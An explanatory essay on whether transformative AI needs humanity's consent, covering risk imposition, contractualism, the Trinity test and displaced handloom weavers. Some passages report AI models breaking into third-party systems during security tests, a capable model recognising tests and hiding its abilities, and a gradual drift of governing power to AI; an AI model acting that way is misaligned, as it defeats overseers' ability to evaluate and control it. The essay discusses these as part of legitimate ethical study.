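# Whether humanity's consent is required for transformative technological change, and who may act for it

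## What the question asks and what consent does

A few companies are building artificial intelligence (AI) that they expect to outdo people at almost every kind of mental work. Some of these companies' leaders say it could kill everyone. As of December 2026, no country has held a vote on whether anyone should build it. Does a change of this size require the consent of the people it will affect, and who may act for humanity if nobody can obtain that consent? These questions of moral and political philosophy are older than AI. Doctors faced a version of them in surgery and medical experiments, and physicists faced another in 1945, before the first nuclear test.

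Transformative AI is AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first term describes an effect and the second an ability, so AI could be transformative without being superintelligent. For example, software that did most office work no better than an average employee, but at a hundredth of the cost, would probably be transformative.

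Companies define superintelligence more loosely. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has described it as systems smarter than humans across a large number of critical actions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Many people in the field also speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *AGI and Democracy* (Lazar and Pascal, 2023) defines as a nonbiological system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person. In September 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that renames AI "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, as The News International reported in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). The phrase may now refer to ordinary chatbots when it appears in federal documents.

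### What the companies say

OpenAI's leaders expect to build superintelligence. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote in *Ten years*, a post for the company's tenth anniversary, that OpenAI was "almost certain to build superintelligence" within ten more years. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalled a night in 2023 when early research results convinced two colleagues that they would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". By September 2026, OpenAI said its AI agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers did, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, expects transformative AI sooner, before the end of the decade. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that one or two more years of the current trend would probably produce "a country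 of geniuses in a datacenter", with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution.

The warnings come from the companies building the technology. In its October 2026 prospectus for a public sale of shares, Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the company also disclosed that four of its models had broken into real third-party systems during security tests, and conceded that capabilities may advance faster than it can develop safety measures.

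A prospectus is a poor guide to probabilities, because companies list remote dangers in it partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down. The document does establish what Anthropic knew and was willing to put in writing.

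In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI development is at real risk of accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow it. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives", as Semafor reported in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

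Leaders of AI companies have also said the public should be involved. Altman wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, not by the labs alone. Five months later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Within nine hours, Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the general idea, according to Berkowitz in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

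Trump and the heads of the major companies then signed an accord at the White House at the end of September. It commits the companies to internal monitoring, outside reviews and oversight by their boards, but it creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, had already asked whether it should be allowed to police itself at all. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) objects that the man proposing to limit the speed of AI development runs the company that is furthest ahead.

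All of this concerns speed and supervision. The people building the technology have given much less attention to whether to build it at all. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing would be "both infeasible and undesirable", though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives as reasons that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that safe construction is possible. These may be good reasons, but nobody outside the companies has had the chance to accept or reject them in a way that would bind the builders.

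### What consent does

Surgery is treatment if the patient has agreed to it, but the same surgery, done with the same skill, is an assault if the patient has refused. Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, stated the rule in 1914, in the case of a woman who said she had agreed only to an examination and woke to find that the surgeon had removed a tumour. He held that an adult of sound mind has the right to determine what happens to their own body. The rule applied regardless of the surgeon's good intentions or the operation's medical value.

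Consent is voluntary permission that makes acceptable an act that would otherwise wrong the person giving it. It works by waiving a right, so nobody needs to ask for a person's consent where that person has no right to waive. A baker who opens a shop opposite another bakery may ruin the older business, but doesn't need its owner's permission, because nobody has a right to keep their customers. "Nobody asked me" is therefore a valid complaint only if somebody had a duty to ask. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether its effects are more like surgery, which requires the patient's consent, or more like the new bakery.

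Where a duty to ask exists, a bare yes does not discharge it. Lawyers and medical ethicists have settled on conditions that a yes must meet:

- The person is competent, that is, able to understand the choice and reason about it. Small children and unconscious patients are not, so somebody else has to decide for them.
- The person has the relevant information: what the doctor proposes, the serious risks and the alternatives.
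- Nobody has obtained the yes by threats, deception or heavy pressure.
- The person can refuse, and refusal stops the act at a cost that a reasonable person could bear.

Permission that meets these conditions is informed consent. It also covers only what the person agreed to. The patient in Cardozo's case had agreed to something, but not to what the surgeon did.

The condition about information does not rule out consent to AI, even though its builders cannot say how large the risk is, as long as they admit this. Volunteers in the first trial of a new drug also face a risk that nobody can quantify, and they can validly agree because the researchers tell them so. The condition about refusal is harder to meet. A company that announces what it will do whether or not people agree is giving notice, which is better than secrecy, but it is not asking for consent.

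In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares Altman, who was about to release OpenAI's GPT-5 model, to a taxi driver annoyed at waiting for a drawbridge. The driver suggests to a passenger travelling with two close relatives that they jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Almost anyone would say no. But this reckless driver has met most of the conditions of valid consent, since the passengers know the odds and the car stays on the bank if they refuse. Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people he might be putting at risk.

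The comparison has limits, and Häggström concedes several. Five minutes is a trivial gain, while AI may do enormous good, and nobody has a reliable figure for the danger of releasing a given model. GPT-5 came out that month and humanity survived it. A good outcome shows that the risk did not materialise, or even that there was none, but it cannot show that the people who took the decision had the right to take it. Häggström's other example, the Trinity nuclear test of July 1945, suggests why. Before the test, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They judged it very unlikely, wanted more work on the question, and went ahead. Scientists now know that ignition was impossible, but the people who ordered the test did not know that when they decided for everyone.

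Securities law requires a company to describe its risks to anyone who might buy its shares. Anthropic's prospectus therefore told prospective investors about a possible financial loss, and they could choose whether to risk it. People who might die in the catastrophe that the same prospectus describes have no comparable entitlement. They also could not count on compensation, which the law usually offers people harmed without their consent, because Anthropic warns, in a passage that Nolan quotes, that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

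### Permission, authorization and approval

Arguments about "humanity's consent" often slide between three things, and the word fits only some of them well.

The surgical patient gives permission, which comes from one person and waives only that person's rights. A passenger in the taxi who objects to jumping has not agreed to it, even if every other passenger wants to jump.

Authorization, also called collective consent, comes from a group through a procedure and binds even the members who voted against it. A town that votes for a new road may build it even if a minority objects. The vote binds the minority only if the procedure was fair and the matter was the town's to decide, so a majority vote could not authorize the removal of a neighbour's kidney.

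Approval is an attitude that polls can measure, but expressing it is not the same as giving consent. Someone who tells a pollster that advanced AI sounds like a good idea has not waived any right or authorized anyone to act, just as a patient who praises surgeons has not consented to surgery. People can also permit things they dislike, so polls that find most people wary of superintelligence do not amount to a veto.

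Häggström explains why permission is hard to apply to a project that affects everyone. If each person has a veto, one refusal can block the project, and such a rule would long ago have stopped the technical progress behind most of the world's wealth. Without a veto, some people will bear consequences they never agreed to, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to calling this informed consent. Häggström concludes that the medical model of consent does not suit engineering on this scale. He asks instead for authorization through elections in which AI risk is the central campaign issue and voters understand it. In August 2025 he saw neither condition met. A year later, ahead of the November 2026 elections, Berkowitz observed that American legislators had begun to think the issue could win them votes. This is somewhat closer to what Häggström wanted, but a vote for a member of Congress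 covers many issues at once, and only Americans could vote.

Lazar, a philosopher, and Pascal, a former White House adviser, set a stricter test. They grant that companies have improved their systems by asking the public how those systems should behave. But they argue that whoever accepts "inputs" still controls the agenda and chooses where inputs are welcome. Democratic control would start earlier, with the decision whether to build AGI at all. They note that societies chose to hold back human cloning. The statements from Altman and Amodei do not meet this test. A say in how people use AI comes after someone has decided to build it, and Amodei has ruled out a pause on grounds that no public has endorsed.

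Amodei replies that a democracy that votes to stop cannot make an authoritarian rival stop, so its citizens would be voting on who builds the technology and under what safeguards, while believing that they were voting on whether it gets built. This is a serious point, and it weakens the case for a national vote as a complete solution, but it does not make the companies' own judgement a form of authorization.

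### What there is to consent to

The builders of superintelligence would need agreement to at least three different things, and a person could sensibly accept one and refuse another.

One is a risk of death. Amodei objects to treating this as a throw of dice with fixed odds, because its size depends on how carefully people build and govern the systems, and thinks the right choices could make it very small. That is fair, but the terms of any permission are then harder to state, since they must cover the care as well as the odds. They would also have to cover repeated releases. Häggström points out that if a 2% chance of extinction is tolerable for one model, the same reasoning would justify releasing the next model, and every competitor's. With independent risks of 2% each, the chance that humanity survives falls below one half at the thirty-fifth release, so accepting the risk of the first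 release does not amount to accepting the risk of the whole series.

The question can also be about consent to a changed world, even if everything goes well. Amodei expects cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, but also serious economic disruption. Häggström argues that upheaval in every part of the labour market, without clear democratic consent, would look like an injustice even if nobody died. The surgical model helps less here, because no one touches anyone's body. Societies adopted the car and the internet without asking each citizen, so anyone who claims a right to be asked about AI has to explain how it is different.

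The last is being ruled by a new power. Altman has warned of a future in which a handful of companies hold power through their control of superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) expects the companies to lose that control to the machines. Lazar and Pascal describe a more gradual route. In their account, AGI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks will probably outperform them at governing too. Institutions will first let it carry out tasks, then choose which tasks to pursue, and finally set the priorities, each time because it does the job better. This can happen without any machine rebelling, because human supervisors will still have the controls but will have stopped using them, as people tend to do with automated systems. Perfectly safe AI would remove the risk of death but not this possibility, so even an excellent proof of safety would answer only part of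 what people might want to be asked about.

### What touches all

The old maxim *quod omnes tangit ab omnibus approbetur* means "what touches all should be approved by all". Modern writers often change "approved" to "decided", which makes the claim larger, since a person can approve a proposal without helping to frame it.

The formula began in Roman private law, in a rule about guardians who jointly managed one child's property. In 531 the emperor Justinian ruled that they could dissolve the arrangement only if all of them agreed, because it touched them all alike. The guardians were few and knew each other, each had a definite legal stake, and "all" meant every one of them.

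Church lawyers of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries took the phrase out of this setting and applied it to the government of dioceses and councils. In 1295 Edward I of England, who needed money for a war with France, quoted it when he summoned the clergy to a parliament, and in 1298 Pope Boniface VIII included it among the general rules of church law. The phrase had originally required each person's permission. A kingdom could not get that from every subject, so "all" came to mean the community acting through representatives, who could authorize a tax and bind even the people who disliked it. The medieval rule was also fairly weak. The historian Gaines Post read it as mainly a right to be summoned and heard, with the decision staying with the king and his court.

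Aguirre makes the modern version of the claim when he writes that a choice as momentous and irreversible as building superhuman AI belongs to "humanity as a whole". But humanity has no parliament like the one Edward summoned. It is also unclear what counts as being touched under the maxim. A risk of death surely does, but if any effect is enough, every large invention needs the world's approval.

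The first question is whether consent is required at all, and for which of the changes AI may bring. If it is required but nobody can get it, or there is no time to try, the second question is who may act without it and on what grounds. AI companies are not waiting for an answer, so the third question is what they and their governments owe everyone else in the meantime.

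## Whether exposing people to a risk of death violates their rights

If people have a right to be asked about anything AI companies do, they have a right to be asked about being exposed to a risk of death. Häggström thinks a company about to release a very capable AI model has even more reason to hold back than the taxi driver at the drawbridge, because the company does not know the odds, endangers eight billion people instead of four, and has not asked them.

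Not knowing the odds and not asking the people at risk do make the company's position worse. It is less clear whether the larger stakes also make it worse, because the possible benefits are larger too. A five-minute delay kills nobody, but if AI leads to cures for major diseases, people will die because of delay. The comparison is therefore more convincing against risking everyone's life for a slightly better chatbot than against taking a risk for a large benefit. It does show that builders aren't permitted to impose the risk just because they share it, since the driver would die too.

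### The argument step by step

Behind the comparison is an argument with four steps:

1. Everyone has a right that others not kill them.
2. This right implies another, that others not expose them to a serious risk of death.
3. Only the person who holds the right can waive it, by consenting.
4. AI developers are exposing everyone to a serious risk of death, and almost nobody has consented.

If all four hold, the developers are violating the rights of nearly everyone alive.

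Hardly anyone disputes that people have a right not to be killed. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal study of states' duty to regulate AI, treats the right to life as the source of the other human rights.

Whether AI poses a serious risk is a question of fact, but nobody has measured the risk, and estimates vary enormously. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, many people put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), the philosopher Émile Torres cites an estimate above 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of stopping AI development, but is sceptical of such scenarios. Someone who believes the true figure is one in a billion can accept the moral steps of the argument and still deny that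 the developers are violating anyone's rights.

Infringing someone's right without their consent is sometimes justified. Martin Smith's *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (2024) retells a case from the philosopher David McCarthy. A man falls suddenly ill and, with no time to ask, takes a drug he needs to survive from someone else's stockpile. He infringes the owner's right but does nothing wrong. Many philosophers therefore reserve the word "violation" for infringements that lack a sufficient justification. AI developers might have such a justification. Nick Bostrom, for example, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Developers who act without consent need a very good reason, but they are not automatically in the wrong.

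The most disputed step is the one from killing to risking.

### Driving, toast and logs

Philosophers call exposing others to a chance of harm "risk imposition", whether or not the harm occurs. Almost everyone imposes such risks daily. The blogger Nicholas Decker uses this fact to defend AI development in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that people who drive to work may run somebody over, and people who go out may catch and spread a disease, so it is hard to object to AI on grounds of rights without hypocrisy.

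Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, accepts the premise about driving. A right against every risk would let any resident of a town forbid everyone else to drive there, and let the drivers forbid that resident to heat a house with coal. Smith gives the example of making toast, which carries a chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Neighbours have no right against others making toast.

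The obvious fix is to limit the right to risks above a threshold. People may still drive, because any one journey poses only a tiny risk to any one person. Hansson reports that regulators and risk analysts usually propose disregarding risks of death below a threshold somewhere between one in a million and one in 100,000, and that proposals above one in 10,000 are hard to find. A 2% risk is 200 times as high as one in 10,000, and a 10% risk is 1,000 times as high. For anyone who accepts the published estimates for AI, Decker's objection therefore fails wherever in this range the threshold is set.

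Probability thresholds become harder to defend if developers reduce the risk. Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best-known modern defence of strong individual rights, thought such thresholds did not belong in a theory of rights. His reason, which Hansson quotes, was that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights just as stealing a fortune does, so a tradition that sets no minimum size for a harm has no basis for setting a minimum probability.

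In one of Smith's two counterexamples, someone picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet, spins the cylinder, points it at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger. With six chambers to a revolver, the risk is one in 600,000, which is lower than many thresholds. Still, a bystander may use force to stop the shooter, and no amount of fun for the shooter would excuse the act.

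In the other counterexample, which Smith takes from McCarthy, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he tips it into a pond he shares with one neighbour, she runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of harm. If he tips it into a river, a million people downstream each run a one-in-a-million risk. If the threshold for violating a right lies between those two figures, he violates his neighbour's right by using the pond but nobody's by using the river. Yet using the river is much worse, because it has about a 63% chance of harming at least one person.

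If a technology exposes each of 8 billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he does not rest his case on this calculation, because combining tiny probabilities with enormous harms can justify almost anything. Hansson gives another reason for caution. Expected deaths are a good forecast when there are many separate accidents, as on the roads, because chance variations average out. An event that might destroy humanity happens at most once. If AI has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the number of deaths from it will be either zero or 8 billion, rather than 8,000.

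### What is wrong with Russian roulette

An account of risk has to explain why Russian roulette with 100,000 revolvers is seriously wrong and making toast is acceptable, though both have a very small probability of killing someone. According to Smith, Nozick suggested that activities such as driving and mining, unlike roulette, are valuable to society and a normal part of life. But the appeal to normality is doubtful, because making toast would be no more dangerous to the neighbours if hardly anybody owned a toaster.

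McCarthy answers that every risk infringes a right, however slightly, and that Russian roulette is worse because the shooter intends the risk. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken. A third party offers him a slice of toast if he plays Russian roulette on his neighbour, and he agrees. He wants only the toast, not to endanger anyone, yet he is hardly better than a man who enjoys the danger. AI developers do not intend to endanger anyone either, but Smith's case shows why that is a poor defence.

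Smith proposes that people use the word "risk" for both the probability of a bad outcome and how much explanation that outcome would need. If the revolver fires and the man dies, his death needs no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in one of the chambers. If a neighbour dies because someone made toast, something else must have gone wrong, such as faulty wiring, a gas leak or the cook leaving the house. Smith thinks people have a right that others not do things to them if death would be a normal result, meaning one that needs no special explanation, however improbable it is.

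Smith does not discuss AI, but the proposal fits the dispute about it well. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* takes as its starting point, claims that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. If that is right, extinction would need no special explanation, and releasing such a system is roulette, no matter how many revolvers there are. Dario Amodei thinks careful builders can make the danger very small. On that view, a catastrophe would be more like a kitchen fire, because it would mean that somebody had blundered. The proposal is hard to apply here because nobody has built a superintelligence, so its normal results are unknown.

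Judith Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, doubts that a right against risk exists. She imagines a landowner who throws a log into a public highway without caring where it lands. A man who walks there every morning might trip over it, and so might a man who is in Hong Kong that day but could conceivably change his plans and fly in. If every risk infringes a right, the landowner has infringed the rights of everyone who could have reached the log. Limiting the right to high risks does not help much, since it is unclear how high the risk must be, or whether the harm to count is a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck.

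Thomson concludes that playing Russian roulette on someone is wrong because it imposes a high risk and nothing in the circumstances justifies it. This explanation does not assume that the victim has a right against being put at risk. It also makes consent less important, because if the victim has no such right, there is no right to waive, and permission is at most one consideration among others. Thomson allows that there may be good reason to impose even a high risk on someone.

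This seems to leave something out. A man who learned that somebody had played Russian roulette on him in his sleep would think that the shooter had not only acted badly but wronged him, and that he would have been entitled to fight back. Smith takes these reactions as signs that a right is involved. Someone who learned that a company had gambled with their life would probably react the same way.

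### When nothing happens

The man in that example slept through it unharmed, so it isn't obvious what he lost. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) sets out an argument from the legal philosopher Stephen Perry that risks are not harms. Suppose experience shows that a quarter of the men who breathe a certain toxin at work become seriously ill. Some workers have the physical traits that let the toxin act and others don't, so each was always going to fall ill or always going to be fine. Observers assign each worker a 25% risk because they don't know who has those traits. Perry nonetheless thinks that imposing a risk can infringe a right, because people have an interest in the security of their lives as well as in not being killed.

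In *Imposing Risk*, John Oberdiek bases the right on autonomy instead. In his view, imposing a risk on someone takes away some of their safe options, much as laying traps limits where people can walk even if nobody steps on one. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, is not convinced that this explains how a risk reduces autonomy when it never leads to harm and the victim never knows of it. The reviewer has a point, since the sleeping man woke with all the options he had the night before. Oberdiek's idea works better for AI, because people know about the danger and cannot avoid it.

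This question matters greatly in judging the Trinity test. Three physicists, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Häggström, they ended their report by saying that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experimental evidence "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". The report is dated 1946, after the test, so the officials who approved the test may never have read that sentence. But by Häggström's account, the doubt was still unresolved when they went ahead.

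Because the project was secret, the people of New Mexico, where the test took place, could not object to the danger, and neither could almost anyone else alive that summer. Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. In its technical report, the company judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". The public could at least read this warning, but only after the company had decided to release the model.

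The Trinity test could not have ignited the atmosphere, so it infringed nobody's right against risk in this respect if that right protects people only from real physical danger, but it may have infringed everyone's if the right depends on what the people taking the risk had reason to believe. The reading based on reasonable belief is better, because nobody can follow a rule that depends on facts they cannot know. Hansson illustrates this with an engineer who sends a heavy load over a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. Although the bridge holds, hardly anyone would say that she did the right thing.

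### Fair exchange and compensation

Hansson holds that everyone has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that other considerations can override this right. He tries a series of rules to work out when someone may impose a risk anyway.

The simplest rule would allow a risk whenever its total benefits outweigh its total expected harms. Hansson rejects it because it lets some people be harmed for the benefit of others. For example, after a gas leak at a factory, the managers could send in a repairman who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a one in a thousand risk of death each. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10, but Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him. The opposite rule would allow a risk only if it benefits the person who bears it. This would forbid driving, since drivers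 put pedestrians at risk and a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's journey.

Exchange can justify the risks of driving, since each driver accepts a risk from the others in return for being allowed to drive. People can also exchange different risks. For example, someone may bear the risk from a factory near their home and buy the products of another factory that puts other people at risk. But a society could make everyone better off through such exchanges and still put almost all the danger on a lower class, whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside society. Hansson therefore adds a condition of justice: people may impose a risk on someone only within a shared system of risk-taking that leaves that person better off and gives them a fair share of its benefits.

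Hansson's rule does not require anyone's permission. It would allow AI companies to continue their work, even over people's objections, if they could show that it gave every person a fair share of benefits worth more than the danger. They would have to show this to each person, and a figure for the total benefit to the world economy would not be enough. Present arrangements don't look much like an exchange. A farmer in Malawi gets no right to endanger OpenAI's staff in return, and the companies' shareholders stand to gain far more than the farmer.

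Steigleder compares how much a general ban would limit people's freedom with how much general permission would reduce their safety. A ban on all driving would severely limit freedom, while permission to drive reduces each person's safety only slightly, so driving should be allowed. Roulette should be banned because a ban would limit freedom only slightly, while permission would greatly reduce safety. A ban on building superintelligence would restrict what a small number of companies may do, so it looks more like a ban on roulette, although it would also deprive everyone else of whatever good the technology might bring.

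Another approach allows risky acts as long as whoever imposes the risk pays for the damage. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines the theory that every infringement of a right creates a duty to compensate, which would permit driving but make drivers pay for accidents. This doesn't work for extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or to receive the money. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* treats reparability as a limit, so that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm greater than anyone could realistically repair. That seems too strict for ordinary life, because no one can repair a death on the road either. But after a fatal crash, survivors can support the dead driver's family and society can learn from what happened, and neither is possible after extinction.

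### Justifying a risk to each person

In 1986 Dennis McKerlie concluded that theories of rights could not handle risk satisfactorily. According to a text from Stockholm University, most recent work in moral philosophy has sidestepped rights and started from contractualism. On this theory, which T. M. Scanlon developed, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. People's complaints count separately and cannot be added together. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* illustrates this with an example from Scanlon. Jones, a technician, is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and a rescuer can free him only by interrupting the World Cup final for ten minutes. Millions of viewers would be annoyed, but none has a complaint nearly as strong as his, so the rescuer should turn off the power.

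Contractualists disagree about when to weigh a complaint that involves risk. Richard Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, illustrates the disagreement with an example. Ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of serious injury from falling debris.

*Ex ante* contractualists consider each person's prospects beforehand. Someone with a one-in-a-million chance of injury has a much weaker complaint than a traveller who would have to give up flying, so flights may continue.

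On the *ex post* version, they consider the complaint of whoever ends up hurt. With these figures, the debris will injure about ten people, and the chance that it injures nobody is only about 1 in 22,000. Somebody will therefore almost certainly suffer an injury such as losing an arm, and that person's complaint counts in full even though nobody can yet name them. It outweighs what any one traveller would lose if flights stopped, so flights must stop.

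Endörfer agrees that banning air travel would be absurd but thinks the *ex ante* version is callous in another way. If a farmer's complaint was worth only a millionth of an arm before the accident, it is hard to see why anyone owes him more than a millionth of the compensation afterwards, or one dollar if full compensation would be $1 million. Endörfer thinks the *ex post* version does better because it can require proper compensation as a condition of letting the planes fly. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) also defends the *ex post* version as a viable option, while admitting that it seems to forbid many valuable activities.

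The table shows extinction's odd effect on this debate by comparing two ways 8 billion people could each face a one-in-a-million risk of death.

| Source of the risk | Each person's risk | Expected deaths | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pollutant that affects each person independently | 1 in a million | 8,000 | Almost 100% |
| An event that kills everyone or nobody | 1 in a million | 8,000 | 1 in a million |

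The *ex ante* complaints are identical. On Endörfer's *ex post* version, a complaint counts in full only if it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer the harm. The pollutant meets that test and the extinction event does not. This version is stricter about aircraft, yet it could be more lenient about the end of humanity than about a pollutant that kills 8,000 people, which is hard to believe. Tomi Francis (2024) argues in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* that the most popular versions of both views are wrong about small risks to large numbers of people.

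The disagreement matters less at the probabilities that people in the AI industry mention. With a 2% risk of extinction, each person has a complaint based on a 2% chance of death. That chance is 20,000 times the farmer's chance of injury, and contractualists of both kinds have to take the complaint seriously. The complaint might still not be decisive. A dying patient whose only hope was a cure discovered by AI would have a very strong complaint against stopping AI development, and contractualists would have to compare it with a healthy child's complaint against continuing. People who might be born later would have no complaint. As Torres explains, contractualists object to extinction only because of what it would do to people who exist.

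### The Faust parameter

Häggström reports that in February 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 2% as his "Faust parameter", his term for the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept. He thought a risk below that figure was not a good enough reason to halt AI development, since many other things threaten humanity and AI might save people from them.

There is nothing wrong with this as a statement of one man's attitude, but Faust wagered only his own soul. A 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths among people with Faust parameters of their own, and being willing to accept a 2% risk for yourself does not give you permission to impose it on somebody who would accept none. Häggström declines to give his own figure, saying only that it is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double digits.

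If the parameter applied to each model separately, it would permit 35 independent risks of 2%, and humanity would have about a 49% chance of surviving them all (0.98^35). Aaronson's 2% covered the continued development of AI as a whole, so this is not an objection to him. For the total risk to stay at 2% over 35 releases, each release could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

The risks from separate releases are probably not independent. If the uncertainty is whether the industry's safety methods work at all, each model that causes no disaster is some evidence that they do, and the total risk would grow more slowly than the multiplication suggests. But methods that work on today's models could fail on much more capable ones, in which case the early successes would prove little. Häggström therefore puts the burden on developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model.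 He does not think their present tests can show this, because no finite set of tests covers every situation that may arise in use, and a sufficiently capable model could recognise a test and hide what it can do.

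## Whether people have a right to be asked about changes that do them no physical harm

Even if developers reduced the risk of death from AI to almost nothing, the technology might still end most paid work within a generation and change how people learn, make friends and spend their days. Häggström thinks this would be an injustice without democratic consent, but does not name the right it would infringe. It is hard to say what right a company infringes when it sells a product that makes somebody's job unnecessary.

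### Losing to a competitor

John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession gains from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. He thought society was right to give "disappointed competitors" no legal or moral claim to be protected from such losses, unless the winner had used fraud, treachery or force. On this view, a translator who loses her clients to a chatbot is worse off but had no right to be asked first, just as a baker has no right to be asked before a rival opens across the street.

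Mill's exception for foul means could matter to the many writers and artists who say that AI companies copied their work without permission to train systems that now compete with them. Their complaint is about how they lost, which Mill's argument doesn't address. But a bus driver replaced by software could not make the same complaint.

Mill's argument also depends on the claim that leaving competitors unprotected serves "the general interest of mankind". That is easy to believe when a few people lose their trade and everyone else gets cheaper goods, but it would need new evidence if most people lost their trade at once.

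Mill also called trade "a social act", which society may regulate. He favoured free trade because it lowered prices and improved quality, not because sellers had a right to be left alone. He was more worried about bans that stop people from buying what they want, such as China's ban on importing opium. Someone who follows Mill can therefore deny that the translator has a veto and still hold that society may decide whether the chatbot goes on sale. But anyone who wants to ban it owes an explanation to the people who want to use it.

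### The handloom weavers

In the 1780s new spinning machines made cotton yarn cheap, and manufacturers needed far more people to weave it into cloth on handlooms at home. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that from 1793 to 1817 weavers earned on average 93% more than they would have if the ratio of their pay to a building labourer's had stayed the same as before. Those high wages made even a slow weaving machine worth buying, so inventors developed one.

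In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) use the weavers to challenge the belief that higher productivity always raises wages. The wages in the table come from their paper, and the other figures come from Allen. There were 240 pence in a pound.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Weekly wage in pence | Power looms | Share of cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 | Hundreds | 0% |
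| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1830 (wage), 1832 (rest) | 227,000 | 75 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | – | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | – | 400,000 | 100% |

A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought an average of 281 pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat around 1800, but only 103 pounds by the early 1820s. Weavers reportedly worked four days a week in the good years, but by the 1830s they worked perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. Few could move to better jobs, because Lancashire had little other work and weaving factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820.

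The power loom doesn't explain all of this loss. Weavers' wages fell by 165 pence a week between 1806 and 1830, but 141 pence of that fall had happened by 1820, when people still wove 90% of cloth by hand. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of weavers grew by 56,000 while their wages fell. Much of the early loss therefore probably came from competition with other handloom weavers, which on Mill's view wronged nobody.

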